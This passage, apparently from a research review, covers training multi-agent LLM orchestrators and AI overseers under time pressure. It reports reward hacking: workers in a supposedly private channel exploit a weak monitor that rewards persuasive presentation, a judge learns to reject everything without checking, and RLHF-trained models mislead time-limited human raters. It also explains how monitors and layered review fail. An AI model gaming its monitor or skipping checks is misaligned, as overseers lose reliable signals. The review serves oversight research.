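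Suppose an orchestrator comparing products from several suppliers spends one step starting three workers, which take 10, 12 and 38 steps, and one step writing the answer. The run has 62 total steps but only 1 + 38 + 1 = 40 critical steps. If the orchestrator splits the longest job evenly between two workers, the total is still 62, but the critical steps fall to 1 + 19 + 1 = 21. Adding ten useless workers that take 5 steps each raises the total to 112 but leaves the critical steps at 21.

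The measure counts time and ignores the amount of computation, so useless workers neither raise nor lower it. Checking does raise it, because a worker that checks the others' results has to run after them, and all its steps count.

### What the swarm achieved

Moonshot trained the orchestrator on tasks that are hard to finish one step at a time, such as searching many independent sources or reading long collections of documents. Moonshot never instructed it to use workers. As training went on, it used more of them at once and its accuracy rose.

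| Score | One agent | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (difficult web research) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own test of large tasks | 41.6% | 58.3% |

On WideSearch, the swarm also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent.

The BrowseComp comparison overstates the swarm's advantage. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and Moonshot counted the single agent as failing if it reached that limit. When Moonshot let the agent discard its history and continue, its score rose to 74.9%, only 3.5 points below the swarm's. Moonshot's own test consists of tasks that suit parallel work, so a large gain there is less surprising.

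These comparisons also don't show how much of the gain came from training, because they compare a trained orchestrator that has workers with an agent that has none. A fairer test of the training would compare the orchestrator with the same model before this training, using the same workers.

In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) considers Kimi the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator, but finds that Moonshot has disclosed too little about the data, the optimiser and the effect of each component for anyone to reproduce it. For example, Moonshot doesn't disclose the schedule for reducing the extra rewards, so an outsider can't tell whether the method works with most reasonable schedules or needed careful tuning.

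### Changing one part of the plan

Moonshot's reward for the result applies to the orchestrator's decisions as a whole. If a plan with six workers succeeds, training reinforces the decision to use all six, including any that contributed nothing.

In *COLLATOR*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) assign credit separately to parts of an orchestrator's plan. The orchestrator writes the whole plan before any worker starts, specifying each worker's duty, its model size (small, medium or large) and which earlier workers' results it will see. The plan's reward depends on whether the final answer is right, with a bonus for using little computation and a penalty for complexity.

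Training begins with the usual comparison of several plans for the same task. Then the trainer takes a plan and changes one field. It replaces a worker's specific duty with a generic one, moves the worker to the next smaller model, or stops it from seeing one earlier result. The trainer runs the changed plan and compares the rewards:

$$\Delta R = R(\text{original plan}) - R(\text{changed plan})$$

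Training makes the original entry in that field more likely if $\Delta R$ is positive, and the replacement more likely if it is negative. This comparison assigns no credit or blame to the rest of the plan. $\Delta R$ is a difference reward for one field of a plan, with the generic duty, smaller model or missing result as the default.

For example, an orchestrator might assign the large model to check the units in a calculation. If using the medium model instead leads to the same answer with less computation, the changed plan gets a higher reward, and the orchestrator learns to use the medium model for that job.

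The extra runs take less computation than full runs. Changing one worker affects only that worker and those that depend on its results, so the trainer can reuse everything else. Chen and colleagues report that training used 8.90 million tokens of worker computation with these comparisons and 7.33 million without, an increase of 21.6%. Both figures count tokens from larger models more heavily.

| | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) | Algebra (AQuA) |
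|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, whole-plan reward only | 83.1% | 93.4% | 85.4% |
| Accuracy, with one-field comparisons | 84.3% | 94.3% | 86.2% |
| Questions in the test | 1,531 | 1,319 | 254 |
| Extra questions right | 19 | 12 | 2 |
| Change in worker tokens | −15.5% | −10.2% | −31.7% |

The gains in accuracy are small, and the gain in algebra amounts to two questions. The saving in computation is more convincing. By the end of training, the orchestrator used about 150 fewer tokens per task, which would offset the extra computation used in training after roughly 10,000 tasks.

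The method is also sensitive to how much weight the comparisons get. When Chen and colleagues doubled the weight, accuracy fell to 78.4%, 87.3% and 77.6%, well below the results with no comparisons, possibly because each comparison relies on a single run of each plan, so a worker's lucky guess can decide which plan training favours.

### Asking a model who caused the failure

Reading the record of a run takes less compute than running it again. If a model could identify from that record which worker caused a failure and at which step, the trainer could penalise that step directly. Researchers call this kind of identification automated failure attribution.

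Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, is still a common test of failure attribution. It contains 184 failed runs, which two multi-agent systems produced using OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). Each run is labeled with its decisive error, the earliest mistake that caused the failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that naming the right agent is easier than naming the right step, because an agent may act many times in a run and picking any of its steps identifies the agent correctly.

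*DeFA* (2026) reports October 2026 results for a simple method in which a model inspects the run step by step. Across three sets of results, the method identified the agent responsible for the error in 41% to 47% of runs and the exact step in 22% to 27%. It came within three steps of the error about 60% of the time. The method is a baseline for newer methods to beat, so these results are a lower bound on what AI can do. AgenTracer, a more specialised approach, is a small model trained on 2,500 failed runs with the errors marked.

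At the baseline's accuracy, a trainer who penalised the step the model picked would penalise the wrong one about three times in four. As with early forecasts, consistent mistakes would do more harm than random ones. For instance, if the model tended to blame whichever worker wrote the final answer, workers would learn to avoid writing final answers.

The labels can be doubtful, since someone had to work out the cause of each failure afterwards. *ReCast* (2026) describes a larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, that avoids this. It contains 12,326 runs that originally succeeded but failed once an error was inserted, so the cause of each failure is known. Like bugs planted in code, the inserted errors may not resemble the ones agents make on their own. *BLADE* (2026) therefore uses both natural and inserted failures. It also withholds the correct answer to the task, which an overseer usually wouldn't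 have.

All these benchmarks start from runs already known to have failed, but in the shop with the deleted filter, more than five months passed before anyone knew about the failure.

### Letting reruns check the model's guess

A model's guess can still help decide which reruns to pay for. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) use guesses this way in PROVER, a method described in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They trained single agents, as most researchers in this area do. Only four of the 56 core methods in Zhang's survey of credit assignment involve several agents. PROVER's procedure could in principle also apply to an orchestrator's decisions.

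The agent attempts each task eight times. If at least one attempt succeeds but fewer than half do, a judge compares a successful attempt with the failed ones and picks a passage of up to four turns that may have made the difference. The trainer then restores the situation just before the passage and lets the agent continue from there eight times. It does the same from just after the passage. The estimated value of the passage is

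$$\hat\Delta = \hat V_{\text{after}} - \hat V_{\text{before}}$$

where each $\hat V$ is the share of continuations that succeed. If the agent succeeds in 3 of 8 continuations from before the passage and 7 of 8 from after it, the passage is worth 0.5. The trainer adds this bonus to the credit for those turns. If the difference is zero or negative, the trainer ignores it.

Jung and colleagues tested PROVER on household tasks in a text game, shopping on a simulated website and answering questions with a search tool. These are the average success rates for two small models:

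| Training method | 2-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the whole run | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| Same, with as many extra runs as PROVER | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| A judge grades each step directly | 54.3% | 62.3% |
| PROVER: a judge picks a passage and reruns set the bonus | 59.4% | 64.4% |

PROVER improved the average by 9.9% and 7.1% over ordinary training. Extra runs alone didn't help, so the point where the reruns started mattered. Choosing the passage at random also gave worse results than letting the judge choose. The judge helped more by proposing passages to test than by grading steps itself, even though the same model did both jobs.

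The 16 continuations apply only to tasks in the right range of difficulty and start partway through a run, so the larger model generated just 2% to 17% more text per training step. The increase in time can be larger. On the search task, each training step took 2.25 minutes, compared with 1.39 for ordinary training.

Eight continuations from each point give only a rough estimate of a passage's effect. If a passage makes no difference and the agent succeeds half the time either way, the estimate will still be positive about 40% of the time, and the passage will earn a bonus. In the search task, 19.5% of randomly chosen passages earned a bonus, compared with 58% to 72% of those picked by a judge, depending on the judge. Some of the judges' bonuses were probably luck too, but the judges clearly did better than random selection.

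This procedure requires restoring the situation exactly, which is easy in a text game. An orchestrator's trainer would also have to restore what every worker had seen and done, and each continuation might restart dozens of workers. If a continuation took 1,000 steps, testing one passage would take 16,000 steps.

### Splitting one monitor's score among several workers

In all these experiments, the trainer knew whether the final answer was right. When the outcome is late or missing, the reward may come from a monitor, another AI that judges the team's work, and the trainer still has to divide that reward among the team's members. *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a small student project by Park at Stanford, tested whether how the reward is divided affects how much the team learns to exploit the monitor's mistakes.

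Three copies of an 8-billion-parameter model worked on programming problems in a shared chat. Their instructions said the chat was private, but a weaker 3-billion-parameter model read all of it and scored the result from 0 to 1. This monitor never saw the tests that determined whether the code worked. Park tried three ways of turning its score into rewards and measured the results on 50 new problems.

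| How each worker earned its reward | Code that passed the tests | Monitor's average score | Overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's full score | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| A separate grade from the monitor | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| The change in score when the trainer redid that worker's part | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.03 |

Overpayment is the monitor's score minus the share of code that passed. With the first two rules, the monitor gave higher scores to teams whose code worked less often. It tended to praise the discussion and presentation. In one case it gave 0.8 to code that failed the tests, because the team had shown a clear understanding and improved its work through peer review.

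It isn't obvious why rewarding the change in score should help. A worker that adds persuasive but useless remarks also raises the monitor's score, so this rule would reward it too. The changes in score were usually small, so this rule may have trained the workers less strongly and given them less opportunity to learn what the monitor scores highly. But success on the training problems rose by 0.13 with this rule and 0.15 with the shared score, which suggests that the workers learned a similar amount.

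Park repeated each condition five times, and the difference in overpayment is hard to explain by variation between repeats. The difference in working code is less certain. The study tested only one pairing of workers and monitor, on one kind of task. The rule that did best also needs an extra score from the monitor for every worker in every run. The study gives reason to test reward-splitting rules on a larger scale before relying on any of them.

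### From short experiments to long deployments

Most academic experiments with teams of language models use runs of 10 to 100 steps, according to Zhang's survey of orchestration, which covers 84 papers, systems and benchmarks up to 4 May 2026. Moonshot says Kimi K2.5 can handle runs of up to 1,500 steps with 100 workers, and its successor, K2.6, can handle up to 4,000 steps with 300 workers. The runs Moonshot used in training may have been smaller.

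The gap matters because the effect of one decision is harder to detect in a longer run. In the earlier example, where verdicts each add one point to a final score, the trainer needs 15 times as many projects when each has 1,500 verdicts instead of 100. Repeating long runs also takes a lot of compute. Many training methods compare eight attempts at one task, which would take 32,000 steps if each attempt took 4,000. Zhang warns that results from short runs may overestimate how well credit assignment works in deployed systems.

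Companies have published little to fill the gap. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can run several agents in parallel, but Zhang found no public account of whether either company uses reinforcement learning to train this coordination.

Zhang divides an orchestrator's job into deciding when to create a worker, whom to give a task, what to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. Researchers had trained the first four in some form, but Zhang found no method that explicitly trained the decision to stop. Runs in the survey ended when an outside check accepted the answer or when they reached a fixed limit. In Moonshot's BrowseComp test, for example, the orchestrator could take at most 15 steps and each worker at most 100.

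Training on the final result may teach stopping indirectly, since an orchestrator that answers too early will be wrong more often. A limit on critical steps also discourages it from carrying on for too long. But neither teaches it to weigh the benefit of one more round against the cost. By the same reasoning as for a critic's comments, another round is worth running only when

$$(1-p)f - ps > c$$

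where $c$ is the cost of the round on the same scale. Suppose the answer has an 80% chance of being right ($p$), another round fixes 20% of wrong answers ($f$) and spoils 2% of right ones ($s$), and a round costs as much as 2 percentage points of accuracy. The next round adds 2.4 points, so it is worth running. The one after that would add only 1.9, so the orchestrator should stop.

To learn this, the orchestrator would need training data on what happens when it continues. Once it stops, nobody sees what another round would have found, as with the shop's rejected changes. A trainer could make a random sample of runs continue past the point where the orchestrator would have stopped and check whether the answers improved. This is practical when a program can check the answers, but slow when the outcomes take months.

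## How overseers judge when time is short

An orchestrator has to decide whether another round is worth the time, and a judge has to decide the same about each check it could run before giving a verdict. If 5% of the work is bad, a judge that approves everything is right 95% of the time. Suppose a real check raises that to 98%. If the time penalty for the check outweighs those three points of accuracy, skipping it is the better policy.

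Skipping a check is sometimes the right choice, because some checks take more time and effort than preventing the mistake is worth. But overseers can learn to skip too many checks if the training signal counts all of that time and effort and only part of the benefit.

### Why delay makes checking look worse

In the shop with the deleted filter, the overseer loses points as soon as it opens a second file, but a missed fault may take five months to cause a crash. If the trainer discounts later rewards by 1% a day, a crash after 150 days counts for 22% as much as an immediate one, and the three points shrink to about 0.66. If the trainer also blames another system for half of the crashes, 0.33 points remain. A check with a half-point penalty would still be worth running for the shop, but the overseer would get more reward by skipping it.

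Even without discounting, the overseer learns how much time skipping saves sooner than it learns how skipping affects accuracy. The time saved shows up in the first few cases, but telling 95% accuracy from 98% takes about 585 cases per group, by the formula used earlier to compare overseers.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) works out when an agent should spend resources to verify something before acting on it. A check has value only if its result could change the decision. In a hypothetical code review, for example, 5% of changes are faulty and sending one back takes 10 minutes. The check catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags 2% of sound changes.

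| Cost of a fault that gets through | Best verdict without the check | Most the check is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Approve | Nothing, since approving is best even after a warning |
| 60 minutes | Approve | 1.8 minutes |
| 200 minutes | Either | 7.4 minutes |
| 1,000 minutes | Send back | Nothing, since sending back is best even after a pass |

An overseer that discounts a fault's 60-minute loss to 22% counts it as only 13 minutes. With a loss that small, approving is the best choice even after a warning, so the overseer has no reason to run the check, however quick it is.

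Real checks are often expensive. *Sherlock* (2025) reports that a single verifier applied to a single output can multiply the waiting time by up to 28.9 and the cost by up to 53.2. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a verifier chose among three candidate actions at every step of a coding agent's work. The average number of steps fell from 46.4 to 38.2, but the total cost rose 2.16 times and the share of tasks solved rose only from 75.5% to 76.2%. Limits on elapsed time, such as Moonshot's limit on critical steps, also discourage checking.

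Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, compared two models for checking maths solutions. The small one read each solution once and output a score, while the large one wrote out its reasoning. Checking 32 solutions took the large model nearly 76 times as much computation as the small one, and more than producing the solutions had taken. When computation was limited, it was better to use the small model, combine its scores with a vote among the answers, and use what remained to produce more solutions. The large model did better only when much more computation was available.

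### One word or thousands

How much accuracy does a judge lose when it has to be quick? Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, tested 16 small models on whether answers to maths, science and general reasoning questions were right. One setting allowed 10 tokens, enough for a one-word verdict. The other allowed up to 8,192 tokens, so the judge could reason first. Each judge gave 64,824 verdicts per setting, though three models that always reason could only take the longer test. These are five of the other 13:

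| Judge | One-word verdict | Up to 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 89.6% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.5% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.6% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.5% | 86.6% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 65.5% |

On maths, 8 of the 13 judges were more accurate when they answered in one word, but on general reasoning, 8 were more accurate when they could reason before answering. Qwen3-4B, for example, improved from 71% to 95% on questions about what a pronoun refers to.

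This is weak evidence that overseers can judge in one word, because these judges had the reference answer. Judging a maths answer then mostly means comparing two numbers, whereas an overseer reading a new code change has nothing to compare it with. The quick judges, unlike the others, were also told to look only at the final answer, so the budget may not explain the whole difference. Laddha and colleagues put the saving at nearly 800 times, but they calculated this by dividing one token limit by the other. The saving is much smaller if the reasoning judge stops after 500 tokens.

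Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, ran a test closer to an overseer's job. Small Qwen 3 models chose the better of two responses, normally without a reference answer, and the researchers switched reasoning on or off. For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the results were:

| Type of comparison | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Computation with reasoning |
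|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 1.5 times |
| Difficult chat | 60.1% | 78.8% | 1.9 times |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 1.5 times |
| Reasoning problems | 77.1% | 96.1% | 2.5 times |

The average gain was 10.5 points for 1.8 times the computation. The waiting time may increase by more than 1.8 times, because a model reads its whole input at once but writes its reasoning one token at a time.

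Reasoning didn't make up for a judge being too weak for the task. Even with reasoning, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 50% on difficult chat and safety, which is worse than chance. For safety, the best use of a small budget was to give the judge written criteria. With them, the 4-billion-parameter model got 95.3% right without reasoning, compared with 87.7% when it reasoned without the criteria.

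The two studies suggest that a quick verdict is good enough when the judge has something to compare the work with, but that judging quickly greatly reduces accuracy when the judge has to work out the answer itself. The code reviewer in the shop had to work out the answer itself, and it also needed evidence from another file, which it could not have found by thinking longer about the changed lines.

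### Errors that more computation does not remove

A judge with enough time can score the same work repeatedly and average the results. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* by having Gemini 2.5 Flash compare successful and failed attempts at computer tasks. The model scored the successful attempt higher 74.7% of the time with one evaluation and 77.4% with 16. Combining scores on three criteria gave 78.3%, while each criterion alone gave between 75.2% and 76.4%.

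Why does repetition help so little? Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, explain it by splitting the error in two. Take one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem, and let $p$ be the chance that the judge fails to rank the correct one higher. Then

$$p = \underbrace{p^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}$$

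The variance is large when the judge often changes its verdict on the same pair, and the squared bias is large when its verdict is consistently wrong. More evaluations make the ranking more consistent, but this helps only if the judge is right more often than not.

Taking a majority vote over many independent evaluations makes a judge more confident, but it improves accuracy only on pairs the judge gets right more than half the time. For example, if a judge gets a pair wrong 40% of the time, a majority vote over 101 evaluations gets it wrong about 2% of the time. If the judge gets a pair wrong 60% of the time, the vote gets it wrong about 98% of the time.

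Buvanesh and colleagues had two models score their own solutions to maths, puzzle and programming problems, up to 20 times each. Going from 10 to 20 rounds of scoring cut the variance by 19% to 28% but changed the squared bias by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66% to 87% of the remaining error, and they estimate this share would reach 91% to 99% with unlimited rounds. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also levelled off. When it chose among eight attempts at each computer task, its choices succeeded about 9 percentage points less often than perfect choices would have.

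Scoring solutions side by side helped the judge more than repeating the evaluation. In one maths problem, the task was to find the smallest possible product of three positive numbers, and an incorrect solution relied on the assumption that all three were greater than 1. The judge gave this solution 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 evaluations when scoring it alone, but only 1 or 2 in 17 of 20 when scoring it alongside three other solutions. In one of these comparisons, the judge noticed that the answers differed and traced the difference to the assumption.

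Changing the judge also helped. When GPT-OSS-20B replaced Qwen3.5-4B as the judge of Qwen3.5-4B's code, the ranking error fell from 0.23 to 0.13, and the top-ranked solution was correct on 71.6% of problems, up from 57.0%. Both judges had 20 rounds, so the gain didn't come from extra repetition. Most of these results are about models judging their own work, though, and a separate overseer might start with less bias.

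### Labels that change the verdict without appearing in the reasons

One kind of bias comes from information that is quicker to use than the work itself. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose between two answers to a question, or two short stories, and give a reason, using 100 pairs of each. The researchers labelled each text with a supposed date or author, then swapped the labels without changing the texts.

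GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the second 1950, and 42% of the time when the dates were swapped. For Gemini, the figures were 58% and 42%. GPT-4o also chose the first answer 18 percentage points more often when it was labelled as an expert's and the second as from an unknown source than when those labels were swapped. With stories, Gemini chose the first one 22 points more often when it was labelled as written by a person and the second as written by a language model.

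None of the judges mentioned a label in their reasons. They praised qualities such as clarity and completeness instead. A date can be relevant, since a factual answer from 1950 could be out of date, but an honest judge would then give that as its reason.

Marioriyad and colleagues did not vary the time or the number of tokens, so their experiment can't show whether hurried judges rely on labels more. Other studies suggest that reasoning can make a judge either more or less resistant to misleading prompts. In the study by Jayarao and colleagues, the judge's choice stayed consistent despite a false claim that 90% of people preferred one response 86.6% of the time without reasoning and 91.8% with it. But Laddha and colleagues found that an instruction to be strict lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7% when it reasoned, and only from 88.2% to 86.9% when it gave one-word verdicts.

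Both models in *The Silent Judge* are old now, and newer ones may behave better. But a plausible reason is still weak evidence that the overseer checked anything. A trainer who wants to know whether a code reviewer opened the second file should look at the log of files it opened.

### Training with a price on checking

Few experiments train a judge with an explicit time penalty and measure which checks it stops running. The clearest evidence of skipped checks comes from a run without such a penalty.

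In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge called Arbiter on solutions to programming contests. Arbiter can write and run tests before accepting or rejecting a program. In a trial run, the reward depended only on whether the verdict was right, and 85% of the training programs were faulty. The average number of tool calls per program fell from 4.9 to below one, and the share of attempts with no tool calls rose from 45% to more than 70%. The reward kept rising, apparently because the judge was learning to reject everything, but accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56% and 58%.

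In the real training run, the researchers rewarded the judge, Arbiter, mostly for showing evidence. A correct rejection alone earned 0.05 out of 1. An input that made the program fail earned another 0.75. In the shop, that could be a request for a missing product that crashes the page. Arbiter also earned smaller amounts for producing a valid input and naming the type of failure. On a benchmark with both sound and faulty programs, its verdicts were right 87.4% of the time, up from 71.4% before training. Across all the tests, the share of faulty programs it broke rose from 40.6% to 62.7%.

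A judge that correctly accepted a program still earned the full reward without giving any evidence, because failing to find a bug doesn't prove that a program is sound. That was tolerable when 85% of the programs were faulty. If only 5% were faulty, a judge could approve every program without checking it and earn 95% of the maximum reward. This fix therefore doesn't prevent the shortcut that matters most for overseers of mostly good work.

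Deng and colleagues also tested a length penalty, because about a quarter of Arbiter's attempts were timing out on long responses. With the penalty always on, the median response first shrank from 25,900 tokens to 17,200, and Arbiter's success rate, the share of faulty programs it broke, peaked at 62.3%. As responses shrank further, to 12,900 tokens, the median number of turns fell from 10 to 7 and the success rate fell to 59.1%. The penalty was now cutting useful checking as well as waste, so the researchers alternated between periods with and without it. They also penalized only successful attempts that were unusually long, so Arbiter never lost reward for a long search that failed, and they did so only when at least a quarter of the attempts at the same program had earned the top reward.

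In *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a judge decides whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. It sees the agent's actions and recent screenshots, and it can send a second AI to inspect the computer. If the judge skips the inspection, it gets a larger reward for a correct verdict but also a larger penalty for a wrong one.

Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point without an inspection and 0.8 with one, while a wrong verdict loses 1 point without an inspection and 0.5 with one. If inspecting makes the judge 95% accurate, it earns an average of 0.735 points when it inspects. Deciding immediately scores higher only when the judge is more than about 87% sure. The reward therefore discourages unnecessary inspections but keeps confident guesses risky.

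The trained judge agreed with the true result in 82.0% of desktop tasks when it could ask for up to two inspections, and in 74.1% when it could ask for none. It also learned to ask for more useful inspections. In a task that required notes on every slide, an untrained judge asked for a comparison of all the slides and never reached a verdict. The trained judge looked for one slide without notes, found it and stopped. When used as the reward for training another agent, the trained judge asked for inspections in 4.3% of cases and gave the right verdict 81.4% of the time. An untrained version asked for inspections in 5.7% of cases and was right 77.8% of the time.

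In *ToolSciVer* (2026), a model that checks scientific claims also improved when its reward favoured efficient use of tools. Its tool calls fell from 1.05 to 0.74 per claim, and its accuracy rose by 4 to 5 points on two benchmarks. So rewarding a judge for checking less doesn't have to make it careless. But these trainers had the right answers during training and could penalise a careless mistake straight away. If outcomes took five months to arrive, training until then could only reward the judge for checking less.

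There is more evidence about workers than about judges, and it is mixed:

- Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *REA-RL*, found that a reward for short answers could make a maths model stop re-checking its work entirely. Rewarding words such as "wait" and "check" when they became too rare, and removing redundant reasoning during training, shortened its responses by 36% with no loss of accuracy.
- Under the length rewards in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025), models backtracked less, but verification kept a stable share of their reasoning. A stable share of shorter reasoning can still mean fewer checks.
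- *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model that received a bonus for the shortest reasoning. The average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while its score from an AI judge improved. The judge never saw the reasoning, so it couldn't penalise the loss.

The maths study also shows that a fixed time limit can cut useful reasoning along with the unnecessary part. Cutting off the model's reasoning after 70% of its length lowered accuracy from 80.4% to 71.1%. Removing only what came after the first correct answer saved 24% of the tokens without lowering accuracy.

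Instructions can have a similar effect without any training. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), wording that encouraged agents to stop early did no harm on clearly specified tasks. On an ambiguous task, agents given that wording failed hidden tests in three of five runs because they hadn't read a requirements file in the project. Agents without it failed in none of five. With so few runs, a split that uneven would happen by chance about one time in six. The shop's reviewer avoided the same mistake by opening a second file.

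### People with too little time

Studies of people have longer records and much larger samples, but they are only an analogy for AI oversight. The closest is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024). They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were right, on questions about long texts and on programming problems. Reinforcement learning based on human preferences made the model's answers more convincing but no more correct. After this training, people's false approval rate was 24 percentage points higher on the reading questions and 18 points higher on the programming problems.

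The study used models that are now outdated. Because every rater had a time limit, it also can't show how many mistakes more time would have prevented. It does show that training a worker can make a fixed amount of checking time less adequate than before.

Research on patent examiners better isolates the effect of time. At the US Patent Office, each promotion reduces the hours an examiner gets per application, and an examiner at grade GS-14 gets roughly half as long as one at GS-7. Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman followed the same examiners through successive promotions and compared each person's decisions before and after losing time. With fewer hours, examiners cited less earlier work, made fewer of the rejections that take the most research, and granted more patents. The additional patents were of below-average quality. Frakes and Wasserman estimated that giving every examiner a GS-7's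 hours would lower the overall grant rate by about 14 percentage points.

Promotion also changes an examiner's pay, experience and authority. But experience builds up gradually, while the hours drop at each promotion, so their effects are easier to separate. It also makes sense that less time leads to more approvals, because an examiner who rejects an application has to find earlier inventions and write an argument, and approving it takes less work. Hurried overseers may likewise drift towards whichever verdict is easier to give, which was rejection in Arbiter's trial run but would be approval for a reviewer that must explain every objection.

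Bert Huang's 2011 article *Lightened Scrutiny* found a similar pattern in courts. From 2002, a surge of immigration cases raised the caseloads of two US federal appeal courts by more than 40%, while the other circuits saw little change. In civil appeals unrelated to immigration, the two overloaded courts became less likely than the other circuits to overturn lower courts' decisions. The surge originated outside the courts, so the difference is unlikely to reflect a sudden improvement in the lower courts' work. But nobody knows which of those decisions were right, so the study can't measure how many errors the appeal judges missed.

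A company can run more copies of its overseer when code changes surge, which a court can't do with its judges. But the company may still limit the overseer's time because extra copies cost too much or because it doesn't want developers to wait. An overseer that learned to skip checks under a time penalty may keep skipping them after the company removes the limit, whereas an examiner who is given more time can return to searching properly.

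## How error rates change as layers of review are added

An overseer that has learned to skip checks will approve some bad work. An obvious remedy is to add a second layer of review, in which another overseer checks whatever the first one approves. How much a new layer helps depends mostly on whether its overseer makes the same mistakes as the one below.

Suppose AI workers produce 1,000 code changes, 100 of them faulty. Each reviewer misses 20% of the faulty changes it sees and rejects 5% of the sound ones. The bottom layer approves 20 faulty changes and 855 sound ones, so 2.3% of the approved changes are faulty. If the next layer makes its mistakes independently, it approves 4 of those faulty changes and about 812 of the sound ones, and the faulty share falls to 0.5%. But if it makes exactly the same mistakes as the bottom layer, it approves all 875 changes, and the faulty share stays at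 2.3%.

Real layers are probably in between. In the middle column below, half of the faults that the bottom layer misses are ones no reviewer can detect, perhaps because all the reviewers are copies of one model. The layers miss the other faults independently and also raise false alarms independently.

| Layers | Bad share, independent mistakes | Bad share, shared blind spot | Bad share, identical mistakes |
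|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.29% | 2.29% | 2.29% |
| 2 | 0.49% | 1.35% | 2.29% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 1.29% | 2.29% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 1.35% | 2.29% |

When the reviewers share a blind spot, a third layer hardly helps, and a fourth makes the approved work slightly worse because it rejects another 39 sound changes and finds almost no faults. Adding more copies of the same reviewer can't fix this, so the company would need a reviewer with different blind spots, such as another model, a test suite or a person.

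### What an upper layer has to learn from

Even when the layers are independent, the upper ones are harder to train. The reviewers below all have the same skill and differ only in the work they receive.

| | Bottom layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty share of incoming work | 10% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Correct rejections | 80 | 16 | 3 |
| False alarms | 45 | 43 | 41 |
| Share of rejections that are correct | 64% | 27% | 7% |
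| Share of verdicts that are correct | 93.5% | 94.7% | 94.9% |
| Same, if the reviewer approved everything | 90.0% | 97.7% | 99.5% |

The last two rows show a problem with rewarding correct verdicts. This reward would teach the bottom layer to review, since reviewing earns more than approving everything, but it would teach the second layer to approve everything, even if checking took no time.

A trainer can correct for this by making a missed fault count for more than a false alarm. For reviewing to beat approving everything, a missed fault has to count for at least 2.7 times as much in the second layer and nearly 13 times as much in the third. Alternatively, the trainer can use WebLoop's discriminability score, which is 0.75 for this reviewer in every layer and zero for a reviewer that approves everything.

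Neither fix supplies more faults to learn from. To collect 100 faulty changes, a trainer has to audit about 4,400 approved changes at the second layer and about 20,000 at the third. Planted bugs are the natural substitute. It would make sense to run them through the lower layer first and train on the ones it misses, which would take about 500 planted bugs for every 100 missed. This would better match real use, where the faults that reach an upper layer are the ones the layer below missed, and those are probably harder to catch than average. For the same reason, the arithmetic so far probably understates the error rate, because it assumes the second layer catches 80% of the faults the first layer missed.

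The false alarms can also harm the bottom layer's training. If the trainer treated each of the second layer's rejections as a correction to the bottom layer, which had approved the change, about 73% of those corrections would be wrong, and the bottom layer would mostly learn to reject sound work. An expert would have to confirm the rejections before anyone trained on them, which is feasible because there are only 59 per 1,000 original changes.

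### Approval in series and in parallel

Reviewers can be arranged so that a project goes ahead only if all of them approve it, or so that it goes ahead if any one of them does. The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985; journal version 1986) compared these arrangements in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, calling the first a hierarchy and the second a polyarchy. They had in mind bureaucracies and markets, respectively. In a market, an inventor whom one firm turns away can try another.

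If a reviewer approves a given project with probability $p$, then with two independent reviewers the project goes ahead with probability

$$p^2 \ \text{(both must approve)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad p(2-p) \ \text{(either may approve)}$$

Parallel review is always more likely than series review to approve a project, whether the project is good or bad, so it makes more false approvals and fewer false alarms. With the reviewers from the code example, series review approves 4 of the 100 faulty changes and 812 of the 900 sound ones. Parallel review approves 36 of the faulty changes and 898 of the sound ones.

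Which is better depends on the projects that split the reviewers, since both arrangements treat unanimous verdicts the same way. Let $\alpha$ be the share of projects that are good, $z_1$ what a good one gains, $z_2$ what a bad one loses, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ the chances that one reviewer approves each kind. Parallel approval is better when

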